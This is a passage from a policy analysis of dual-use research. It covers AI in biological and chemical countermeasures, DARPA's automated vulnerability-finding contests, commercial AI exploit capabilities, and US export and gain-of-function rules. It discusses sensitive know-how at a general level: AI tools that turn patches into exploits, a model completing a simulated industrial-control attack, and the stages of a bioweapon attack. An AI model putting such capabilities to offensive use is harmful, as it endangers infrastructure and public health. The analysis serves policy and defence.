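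The programme has since ended, and no public evidence shows that anyone has made a weapon from it, but suspicion has continued. The War Zone's *DARPA's Virus-Carrying Bugs Aren't Officially Weapons* discussed the dispute alongside Russia's unsupported claims about a secret US weapons programme in Georgia. In 2022, an article in a Chinese state newspaper still questioned why the US military was involved in farming (Song, 2022, in *Exposed*). DARPA's openness did not persuade these governments, but it let independent scientists read the plans and object. Openness also gives hostile readers access to the results.

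DARPA has continued its work on insects with GUARDIAN, a programme begun in late April 2026 to find ways to control the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of livestock. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the aim was to give decision-makers "credible, well-governed, evidence-based options". The screwworm is already harming farms, so the programme's peaceful purpose is much easier to believe.

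### The case for military countermeasures

Soldiers, or civilians in a terrorist attack, may be exposed to an agent that has no treatment. Drug companies have little reason to develop medicines for an attack that may never happen, so governments must pay for most of them. Much of the money in this field has come from defence. In 2014, DARPA alone supplied $110 million, almost 60% of US funding for synthetic biology, according to *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*.

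A stockpile protects only against the threats its planners expected, so DARPA and other defence agencies have paid for methods that can produce new treatments quickly. In 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million for work on messenger RNA, which the company later used in its Covid-19 vaccine. The award shows how defensive research can benefit the public, although it was not for an AI project.

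AI can shorten the design stage. In 2024 a team led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with support from DoD's chemical and biological defence programme, published a redesign of an antibody that no longer worked against new variants of the Covid-19 virus. The computer proposed changes without the usual rounds of laboratory trial and error, and the redesigned antibody worked against the variants and protected animals. An antibody that blocks a virus is hard to turn into a weapon. The ability to predict how small changes affect how well an antibody binds to a virus is more sensitive, because it could also help someone find changes to a virus that defeat a treatment.

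Designing countermeasures quickly matters most when the agent is new. A working countermeasure may also discourage an attack, because an enemy gains less from a weapon whose effects doctors can treat. Supporters can argue that hostile states already have older agents, so better design tools may help the defender more than them. The defender's advantage is smaller than it looks, however, because a new medicine still has to pass safety tests and reach patients in large quantities, and AI design does not directly speed up either step.

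Automated chemistry raises the question more sharply because it connects a design to a physical product. DARPA's Make-It programme helped pay for a system at MIT that combined software for planning chemical synthesis with a robot that carried it out. In 2019 the team reported making 15 drugs or drug-like substances, though chemists still had to fill in details the software left out. The military benefit is that a force far from home could make medicines it had run out of. Urbina and colleagues cited the same work as a sign that a complete cycle of designing, making and testing toxins was becoming feasible. Another DARPA programme, Accelerated Molecular Discovery, sought AI systems that would run such a cycle for useful molecules, including medicines and safe substitutes for chemical agents in defence tests.

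The remotely operated cloud laboratories that DoD plans to fund could give many more people access to equipment and practical skill they lack. Their operators can check customers, keep records and refuse orders, which nobody can do once a model is on a user's own computer. Whether these laboratories add to the danger will depend largely on how strict those checks are.

DARPA has sometimes paid for scrutiny along with the science. Its Safe Genes programme, funded from 2017, supported work on legal, ethical and dual-use questions in the teams developing gene-editing methods, as *Interdisciplinary development of a standardized introduction to gene drives for lay audiences* explains. Sponsors other than defence ministries can also fund such work. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up work on medicines and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, has £100 million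 of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Materials, skill and testing

Designing an agent is one step in a long process. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into stages, from the number of people with the resources and the intent, through technical and operational success, to the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. In such a model, failure at any stage stops the attack, and help at one stage raises the whole risk in proportion. If AI made one stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the attack would become 1.4 times as likely. If it did the same for three stages, the attack would become about 2.7 times as likely, though a very small probability would still be very small.

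Materials are the easiest stage for governments to control. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in the autumn of 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them qualified praise, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Controls on chemicals are weaker in places. Urbina and colleagues wrote that hundreds of companies worldwide will make a molecule to order, with few if any checks against new and extremely toxic ones.

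A lack of practical skill has stopped determined groups before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, but its biological attacks failed, and its chemical attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than it had hoped. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, warned that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. As Hindustan Times explained, scientists also need to know why one experiment failed and how to fix the next, which a textbook alone cannot teach. AI that can look at a failed experiment and suggest a remedy helps with this problem, which makes the improvement between the 2025 and 2026 models more worrying than any list of molecules.

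Testing may be the hardest stage to avoid. A predicted toxin might break down in storage or prove harmless, and an altered virus often spreads less well than the original. An attacker would have to test a new design, which takes time, facilities and a willingness to run serious risks. Known agents need less testing, so a small group will often find one more practical than a new one designed with AI. No public evidence shows that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself or made a dangerous biological agent in a laboratory without supervision, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* noted in October 2026.

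Limits on information and materials protect much better against individuals than against governments. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which concludes that such limits may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter. A state has laboratories, experienced staff and lawful reasons to buy dangerous materials, and it can describe the programme as defensive.

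## Cyber defence: when finding a flaw serves both repair and attack

Turning a flaw in widely used software into an attack takes much less work than turning a computer-designed toxin into a weapon. Someone still has to make, test and deliver the toxin, but the victims of a software attack already run the faulty program, and copying the attack takes almost no effort.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. Defenders and attackers both start by finding the mistake and confirming that it is real, and their work can be identical up to that point. A defender then reports it, usually in private, to the program's maintainers, who write a correction, called a patch, for users to install. An attacker keeps it secret and builds an exploit, a working attack on the flaw.

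A published patch also shows any careful reader which part of the program was wrong. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reported that Google had discovered an AI tool built to create attacks from patches. A patch therefore protects the people who install it but can, for a while, make everyone else less safe.

### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge

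DARPA has twice used public contests to automate the search for flaws. It launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 and spent about $55 million on it over three years. In the 2016 final, seven machines competed for almost ten hours without human help. Each had to patch flaws in software it had never seen while looking for weaknesses in its opponents. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) described the aim as finding and patching flaws before adversaries could exploit them. Brumley (2018), whose company built the winning machine, Mayhem, called it an "offense and defense contest", which also fits the rules.

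Mike Walker, who ran the programme, told reporters that "all security tools are dual-use", meaning that they serve attack as well as defence. He thought the difference between attack and defence was often secrecy, and that people could openly patch the flaws they found in the open (Kerner, 2016, *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*).

A little over a year later, DoD signed a two-year, seven-figure contract with Mayhem's makers to look for flaws in military systems, including Navy ships and aircraft. CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner* noted that the software could also be used for offensive hacking, although the contract listed only defensive uses. Brumley said he had turned away a handful of foreign military organisations. Mayhem's use thus stayed defensive because of the contract's terms and the seller's choice of customers, and either could change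 without any change to the software.

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a civilian health research agency. DARPA said the aim was to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. Anyone may read and change open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it. Andrew Carney, the programme manager, said that some highly critical projects depend on one unpaid person.

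The new contest had no attacking round. *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), describes how the organisers planted flaws in 24 real open-source projects. Most of the flaws were newly written so that no AI model could have seen them in training. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, when their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models.

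The organisers awarded up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for repairing it. A report that correctly matched a flaw with its repair could earn up to seven more, and a wrong match could lose as many. Later submissions earned fewer points. A system that found flaws and left them unrepaired would have scored badly, so DARPA's defensive aim shaped what the teams built. To prove a flaw, a system only had to make the program misbehave, for example by crashing it, and turning that into a usable attack usually takes more work.

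### What the finalists found and repaired

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Teams submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per competition task. DARPA compared this cost with the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The $152 presumably leaves out two years of engineering, so the comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were.

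The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. According to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, the security firm Ada Logics checked the findings and passed verified ones to the maintainers.

Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard automated testing method, with no language model, and it found 34 of the 63. The finalists found 22 that this method missed, probably thanks mostly to language models. Reliability decided much of the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working while others broke down. Several of the researchers belonged to that team and others had organised the contest, although they also published the winning system's failures.

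Bad repairs are a more serious problem than missed flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general AI coding tools. Experts who read the patches that passed every automatic check found 38% to 46% of them wrong. Some hid the symptom, some changed what the program did, and a few added new flaws. Even the more accurate finalists got roughly one patch in five or six wrong. A maintainer who installs such a patch may stop looking for the real fault, while an attacker can discard a failed exploit and try another.

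### Why DARPA gave the systems away

DARPA's Kathleen Fisher says in the agency's *AIxCC* (2025) that all seven finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software to collect their prize money. One team also released a version that runs on a laptop.

Carney explained the reasoning before the final, in SIGNAL Media's *AI Cyber Challenge Prepares for Final Battle*. He cited a study of nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, which found that the most active ransomware gangs had exploited only four of them. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.) He concluded that attackers already have more flaws than they use, while defenders lack enough capacity to analyse and patch their own software. On that view, a free tool that does both helps defenders far more than attackers.

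His evidence covers criminals who want money from many victims and can reuse a few reliable exploits. A state trying to get into one particular power station or air-defence network may need a flaw that nobody else knows about, so a better search tool could matter a great deal to it. Zhang and colleagues accept that others could adapt the finalists' designs to produce exploits automatically, but judge that the benefits of faster repair outweigh this risk.

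The record since the release partly supports DARPA. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and that DARPA had paid them $830,000 from a $1.4 million fund for this work. Operators of critical infrastructure were much slower to adopt the tools. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some saw no need, and others could not get permission. After the 2016 contest, Brookings had similarly warned that the difficulties of corporate security teams are "seldom technological" and that software vendors can be slow to supply patches.

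### What commercial models changed in 2026

The security company Forescout tested 50 AI models and found that all could complete basic vulnerability research and half could produce working exploits by themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. A year earlier, 55% had failed the research tasks and 93% had failed the exploit tasks. One freely downloadable model completed the basic tasks for less than 70 cents in total.

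In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws and write exploits on its own. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software first. Help Net Security reported in May that Anthropic and its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outside firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of the serious ones in open-source projects, and over 90% were real.

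Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said Mythos had found one confirmed minor flaw in his code and called its launch a "marketing stunt", according to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*. But the same article describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a newer version of Mythos became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Software flaws are most likely to kill people when they are used to attack such systems or hospitals.

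Finding a flaw also takes less skill than it used to. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on running on more than 40,000 websites.

These developments make the military's share of the risk smaller than it looked in 2025. The finalists already depended on commercial firms, and about 94% of their spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who downloads a finalist's system gets the software that organises the search but still has to supply a model. An attacker in late 2026 could do much of the same work with a commercial model and no DARPA code, so withdrawing the code now would protect very little. DARPA still contributed to the risk, because its contests trained specialists and showed how to combine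 AI with older testing tools, and stronger models can use the same methods. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, now works with OpenAI. According to its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), its engineers reported hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in their first week.

DoD's other roles matter more than its research grants. It owns a great deal of old software that needs patching. It also has a reason to keep some flaws secret, because it can no longer count on using a flaw against an enemy once it has reported it for repair.

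### Speed of repair against speed of attack

Defenders can search their own code before releasing it, and one good patch protects every user who installs it. Attackers, however, may need only one flaw that defenders missed. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, expected attackers to benefit disproportionately because organisations had built their patching routines for a slower pace.

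Recent figures suggest that attackers are benefiting more than defenders. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* cites Google's count of flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed, which rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to eleven in 2026, with 22 in August. Better detection could explain some of the rise. After an AI agent found a flaw in a commercial product, one group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

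Maintainers are also falling behind. Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings in open-source software by early November 2026 and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). About 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes dated from after the start of September. VulnCheck sells security data, and its count misses a good deal, including flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

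A simple calculation shows how much depends on patching. Suppose that 10,000 computers run a program with one undiscovered flaw. If no defender looks for it, attackers find it themselves with probability p and can reach every machine. If defenders find it and publish a patch, attackers learn from the patch and build an exploit with probability q, but by then a share r of the machines is safe. The expected number of machines open to attack is

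without a defensive search: 10,000 × p

with a search and a patch: 10,000 × q × (1 − r)

The search helps when the second number is smaller, that is, when r is greater than 1 − p/q. In the table, q is 80%.

| Chance that attackers find the flaw alone (p) | Machines open to attack, no search | Machines open to attack, 70% patched in time | Share that must be patched in time for the search to help |
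|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,400 | More than 87.5% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 2,400 | More than 50% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 2,400 | More than 12.5% |

With 70% of machines patched in time, the search more than doubles the danger in the top row and cuts it by about two thirds in the bottom one. Carney argues, in effect, that q is low because attackers ignore most flaws. If q is below p, the search helps even when hardly anyone installs the patch. AI that turns patches into exploits raises q. But the spread of good models also raises p, and as p rises, leaving a flaw alone becomes the more dangerous choice. That is the best reason for defenders to keep searching in 2026, even though they patch slowly.

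Early access to a tool gives defenders time to raise r before attackers arrive. In May an executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put that head start at three to five months, so by his estimate it ended no later than October. Early access went mainly to large companies and major open-source groups. A small hospital that buys its equipment from a slow supplier gained little.

Some machines never get a patch. If 20% of the 10,000 are too old or too specialised, r cannot exceed 80%. In the top row of the table, 1,600 machines would then remain open to attack however quickly the others were patched, compared with 1,000 if no defender had looked for flaws. Military equipment is likely to include such machines, since officials have reported vulnerabilities in old weapon systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous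 IT Flaws*. Owners of machines that can't be patched can disconnect them, watch them closely or replace them without finding more flaws.

Operators of critical infrastructure often run customised equipment and struggle to test patches on it. The finalists' systems can check that a patch works, and Carney said that his conversations with such organisations usually focus on this ability. Funding the testing and installation of patches raises r, while more money for finding flaws could even lower it by giving tired maintainers more reports to sort.

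## How dual-use status is assessed

Carney's case for giving away the contest systems concerned one set of tools. Funders and universities cannot argue at that length over every project, so they use standard tests. Export officials compare a product with a list of technical specifications. For more than a decade, US funders compared biology projects with a list of dangerous agents and experiments, and since July 2026 a new policy has required them to consider what a project might produce. Some scholars would rather weigh several factors together, such as how much harm a technology could do and how easily someone could misuse it. Export lists use "dual use" in the trade-law sense, while the biology rules and the scholars use it in the research-ethics sense, which concerns serious harm.

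### Lists with technical thresholds

The United States keeps military items on one list and dual-use items on another, the Commerce Control List. The European Union's dual-use list is an annex to a 2021 regulation, and its member states control arms exports separately. Governments negotiate many of the dual-use entries through groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has about 40 members, so American and European entries often have the same number and much of the same wording.

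Thermal cameras are an example of how a control-list entry works. Many uncooled models that record more than nine frames a second fall under entry 6A003, while those that record nine or fewer are exempt from its stricter controls. Nine frames a second is enough for a firefighter searching a smoky room but makes it hard to follow a fast target. An engineer can tell from the data sheet whether a camera exceeds the limit, without knowing anything about the buyer.

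US officials have applied the same idea to AI chips. In 2023 they set the main threshold at 4,800 on a simple score:

score = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per operation)

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800 and is on the list.

Software is harder to list for export control than hardware because it has no physical specification, such as frame rate, to set a limit on. In January 2020 the US Commerce Department used a temporary category to control exports of one kind of AI program, used to train neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial imagery. The entry covered only programs that combined several features, including a graphical screen on which the user picks out examples of the object, so it did not cover a program that did the same job without that screen.

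Five years later the Biden administration tried a threshold for whole models. Its rule would have controlled the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) of unpublished models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before most of it was due to apply. The rule would not have covered the detectors behind military image recognition. R-CNN's specialised training took 13 hours. Even at five trillion operations a second, a high estimate for a graphics card of R-CNN's period, that comes to about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than one 400-millionth of the threshold.

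The American and European systems also have catch-all clauses. An exporter may need a licence for an unlisted item after learning that the buyer wants it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in certain countries. Under these clauses, the buyer's intent matters only if the exporter knows about it. Openly published research is mostly exempt.

### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

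In 2011 two laboratories reported making a dangerous bird flu virus spread between ferrets, and scientists argued publicly about whether journals should print the details. The first policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) followed in 2012 and applied to federal agencies. A second, in 2014, set duties for universities and other institutions.

Reviewers under these policies first checked whether a project used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, then whether it could be expected to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent easier to spread. If it met both conditions, they judged whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm. Most laboratories could stop at the first step because they held none of the listed agents or toxins.

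The list was convenient, but it covered only what its compilers had thought of. It did not include the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. Guidance from 2017 added a separate review for pathogens that might cause a pandemic, whether or not they were on the list, but outsiders could see little of how it worked. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, urged the health department to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks.

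In 2024 the White House combined these policies into one, which used a longer list of agents to define one category of research and pandemic potential to define the other. West and Bohn (2025) explained in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, planned to apply it. The policy barred federal funding for either category of research in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. University staff who had to apply the policy found much of its wording ambiguous.

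The 2024 US policy on dual-use research was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months. In the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

### The policy of July 2026

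The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026. The policy drops the list of agents but keeps the seven effects of 2012 almost word for word, which it describes as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It uses the phrase "dual use" only in the titles of the policies it replaces.

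Federal agencies may not fund DGOF research, which has two defining conditions. The work must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes in a biological agent:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or the protection a vaccine gives
3. making it resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect
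4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". OSTP's examples include a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle and trade losses in an important farm product. OSTP also counts an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Biological agents include toxins from living things. They also include microbes that damage equipment or supplies, so a military study of bacteria that corrode fuel tanks would involve a biological agent.

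Potential DGOF research is work that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and have such consequences. Federal agencies may fund it after an independent review confirms that it is not DGOF research. For example, trying to make a dangerous bacterium resistant to the standard drug is DGOF research if the result could cause serious harm, while studying the same bacterium under conditions where resistance might plausibly appear is potential DGOF research.

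OSTP explains "potential" as an outcome that relevant experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. It gives no number for that phrase or for "substantial risk". ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal health preparedness office, presents the policy as a single clear standard in place of "multiple, complex and subjective policies". One standard is simpler than four, but two competent virologists may disagree about what is non-trivial, whereas a non-specialist could check the old list of agents.

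#### What researchers and institutions must do

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and confirm the decision in writing. The university or company certifies that the decision is correct. If the project might qualify, the investigator makes a first analysis of its risks and benefits with an institutional review entity. This is a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

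If the funder is interested, the investigator and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. It may also include cybersecurity measures, limits on access to the laboratory, and a warning to journals before the team submits a paper. The whole file goes to a single government-wide review body, whose members cover fields from microbiology to ethics, law enforcement and national security. The review should take no more than 90 days and ends with a recommendation to the funder, which makes the decision.

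Funded scientists must keep checking whether their projects involve dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. If a project begins to look like potential DGOF research, they must halt it and inform the funder. If it may have become DGOF research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

An institution or investigator that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. A scientist who fails to recognise and report unplanned DGOF research can face the same penalties. Award contracts will also state that compliance is "material" to payment, a term from the law against defrauding the government, so falsely certifying compliance could lead to a fraud case.

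The review body may check up to 25% of all "no" answers each year, so a false "no" would have at least a 75% chance of escaping that check, although funders also look at every answer. Answering "yes" adds months of work for an honest applicant. The heavy penalties make sense as a way to offset the incentive to answer "no", but they also fall on scientists who guessed wrong.

#### Defence research and the fast track

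The policy covers every federal agency that funds or conducts life-science research, including DoD. It also covers scientists in the government's own laboratories.

Defence research can get a faster review. The head of an agency may request one if the likely benefits exceed the risks and the work is "critical to national security", a phrase that OSTP does not define. The agency head must first consult the director of OSTP and the president's national security adviser. The review should then take 30 days or less. The only other ground for a faster review is a declared health or farming emergency.

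The fast track shortens the review without lifting the ban on DGOF research. Still, the department that wants the work done also describes it as critical, and a 30-day review leaves less time to challenge that description. The review body must publish its recommendations every year but may leave out information that could compromise national security, so outsiders may learn least about the military cases.

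Critics worry more about research the policy may stop. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports warnings from infectious disease specialists that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in The Wall Street Journal, arguing that some research is "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy permits work on medical countermeasures and directs reviewers to weigh their benefits against the possible harm, but its opening section rules out some research "in any circumstance", so a scientist who needs a resistant strain to test a new drug cannot be sure which passage will apply.

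### What has happened since July

The review body was due by 18 October 2026. Guidance for institutions and a list of foreign "entities of concern" were due by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and name a contact person.

There is little sign that the main parts of the policy are in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July notice, says that projects already flagged as potential DGOF research will stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. Many of those pauses date back to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued that June. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still described the projects as paused on 24 November and showed no NIH guidance on the policy. Its newest entry was dated 16 November, so it may have missed a late announcement.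 No public announcement of the review body or the list of entities seems to have been made by early December.

For now, the ban and the pause have more practical effect than the review meant to let safe projects through. The fast track also cannot work until the review body exists.

### Work done only on a computer

OSTP's policy applies to in silico research when a proposal uses computer results in a plan to create or modify a biological agent and that plan would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern.

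A federally funded team is therefore allowed to build software that designs new biological agents. If it proposes to make one of the riskier designs in a laboratory, it needs a review and may be refused funding. A computational biologist must still complete the written attestation, because OSTP's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics.

The exception for entities of concern depends on a project's partners, not on how dangerous the software is, so two identical projects can be assessed differently if one has a partner in a listed country. Until the government publishes its list, universities can only guess which partners count, though the seven countries named under the 2024 policy are an obvious starting point.

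There is a reasonable case for exempting computational work from review. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that an AI-generated design may never work. Reviewing every model would also take up experts' time on harmless projects.

The objection is that the policy does not bind people without federal funding, who can use a model once another team has published it. According to the policy itself, stopping privately funded work needs new laws. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but the policy gives the group no deadline and no power to stop a project.

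The new rules on ordering synthetic DNA cover part of this gap. Under the policy of 5 November 2026, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence. The deadline is 13 July 2027, or 11 October 2027 for benchtop machines that make DNA. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of design software. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US standards agency has warned that AI might design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would miss.

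### Grading models and grading data

Officials and scientists had already tried to assess biological AI directly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold later proposed for exported weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens came with voluntary guidance on in silico research, which ended along with the policy.

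A computing-power threshold is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. In 2024 a group led by Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed testing what models can do, giving priority to abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Such tests measure the risk more directly, but they come after a model has been trained, and the results can go out of date if a user trains it further. Steph Guerra, who built up the US government's capacity to evaluate AI models for these dangers, now argues for several layers of protection in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

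Pannu also worked on a proposal to act earlier, by controlling the data that models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from them. Level 0 covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. From level 1 data, a model might learn only general patterns in certain viruses. Level 2 covers properties relevant to animal pandemics, level 3 covers properties relevant to human disease, and level 4 covers what makes a variant more dangerous than the natural forms.

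Controls would tighten with each level. Approved scientists would work with the most sensitive data inside a secure computer system, where they would run their own code, and only checked results could leave. Models trained on the most hazardous material would also stay inside. The restrictions would lapse for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

The evidence for this approach comes from models trained without certain viral data. These models did worse on tasks involving viruses, and one improved when researchers trained it further on data it had lacked. Leaving data out of training therefore gives limited protection if anyone can download the data and add them back. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want controls on the data themselves.

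Their scheme assumes that a model needs closely related data to gain a dangerous ability. They point out that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences without laboratory measurements. If models learn to generalise from ordinary data, the levels would need revising. The proposal also concentrates on new data, and nobody can withdraw what is already public.

### Tucker's factors

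In *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, developed a broader test for assessing a technology without a list. Assessors rate the risk of misuse on four factors: how easily people can get the technology, how easily they can misuse it, how much harm could follow, and how soon.

Assessors then rate how well governments could control the technology. Equipment is easier to control than information, and a technology confined to a few countries is easier to control than one that has spread. Assessors also consider how mature the technology is, how fast it is changing, and how much it combines different fields. They use both ratings to choose among laws, voluntary guidelines and professional norms, and weigh what each would cost.

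The second rating is more unusual. A technology may be dangerous and still be a poor subject for a ban, because a ban would burden honest users and hardly slow anyone else. Tucker's approach can also handle things that nobody foresaw when the lists were written. Its drawback is that two careful assessors may reach different answers, with no number to settle the matter. Funders are not required to use the approach.

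### Three invented projects

Suppose that DoD funds three university teams, all of which intend to publish their work.

The first team builds an object tracker that follows a moving object in drone video and finds it again after it passes behind a tree. The team trains it on public footage of cyclists and deer.

The second team, which makes no chemicals, builds a toxicity predictor for a chemical defence programme. The predictor estimates how poisonous a compound is from its structure, so that doctors can prepare for unfamiliar threats.

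The third team builds a **flaw finder**, which searches source code for mistakes, produces an input that makes the program crash, and drafts a patch.

| Test | Object tracker | Toxicity predictor | Flaw finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export lists | Usually unlisted | Unlisted, though many toxic chemicals are listed | Usually unlisted |
| Agents and experiments (2012 and 2014) | Outside | Outside, because it uses no listed agent | Outside |
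| Expected outcomes (July 2026) | Outside | Not prohibited unless an entity of concern takes part | Outside |
| Tucker's factors | Easy to get and use, hard to control | Severe possible harm, but hard to carry out | Easy to get and use, with harm that depends on the target |

Export lists come closest to covering the tool that finds software flaws. In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control software that creates, directs or delivers "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. Security researchers complained that this could cover their ordinary work, and a 2017 revision exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. A tool that only crashes a program and suggests a repair should fall outside this control, but adding a module that builds and delivers working attacks could make it subject to control.

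The July policy does not cover the toxicity predictor, both because the work is purely computational and because the synthetic chemicals it scores are not biological agents. Bloomfield's data levels would not restrict it either, because they deal with pathogens. If the team extended the model to natural toxins and proposed to make a more harmful version of one, the project would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research if the consequences could be serious enough.

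The biology rules do not cover the object tracker. A version specially designed for a missile would be a controlled military item. The tracker's rating under Tucker's factors depends on whether the assessor counts a lawful attack as misuse. An assessor who does will rate it as a serious risk that already exists. One who does not will worry mainly about terrorists and criminals, and will probably rate it lower than the toxicity predictor.

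R-CNN, YOLO and the 2022 toxicity exercise by Urbina and colleagues would have met only Tucker's test for dual-use status, even under the 2026 rules.

General AI methods fall outside the formal tests because they lack the features those tests depend on. A control list needs a measurable property that separates the dangerous version from the harmless one, but a tracker uses the same code whether it follows a cyclist or a lorry. The biology rules apply only to work that involves, or is expected to involve, a biological agent in a laboratory. Both kinds of rule therefore apply only once someone adapts a method to a weapon or an organism, and by then the method itself is usually public.

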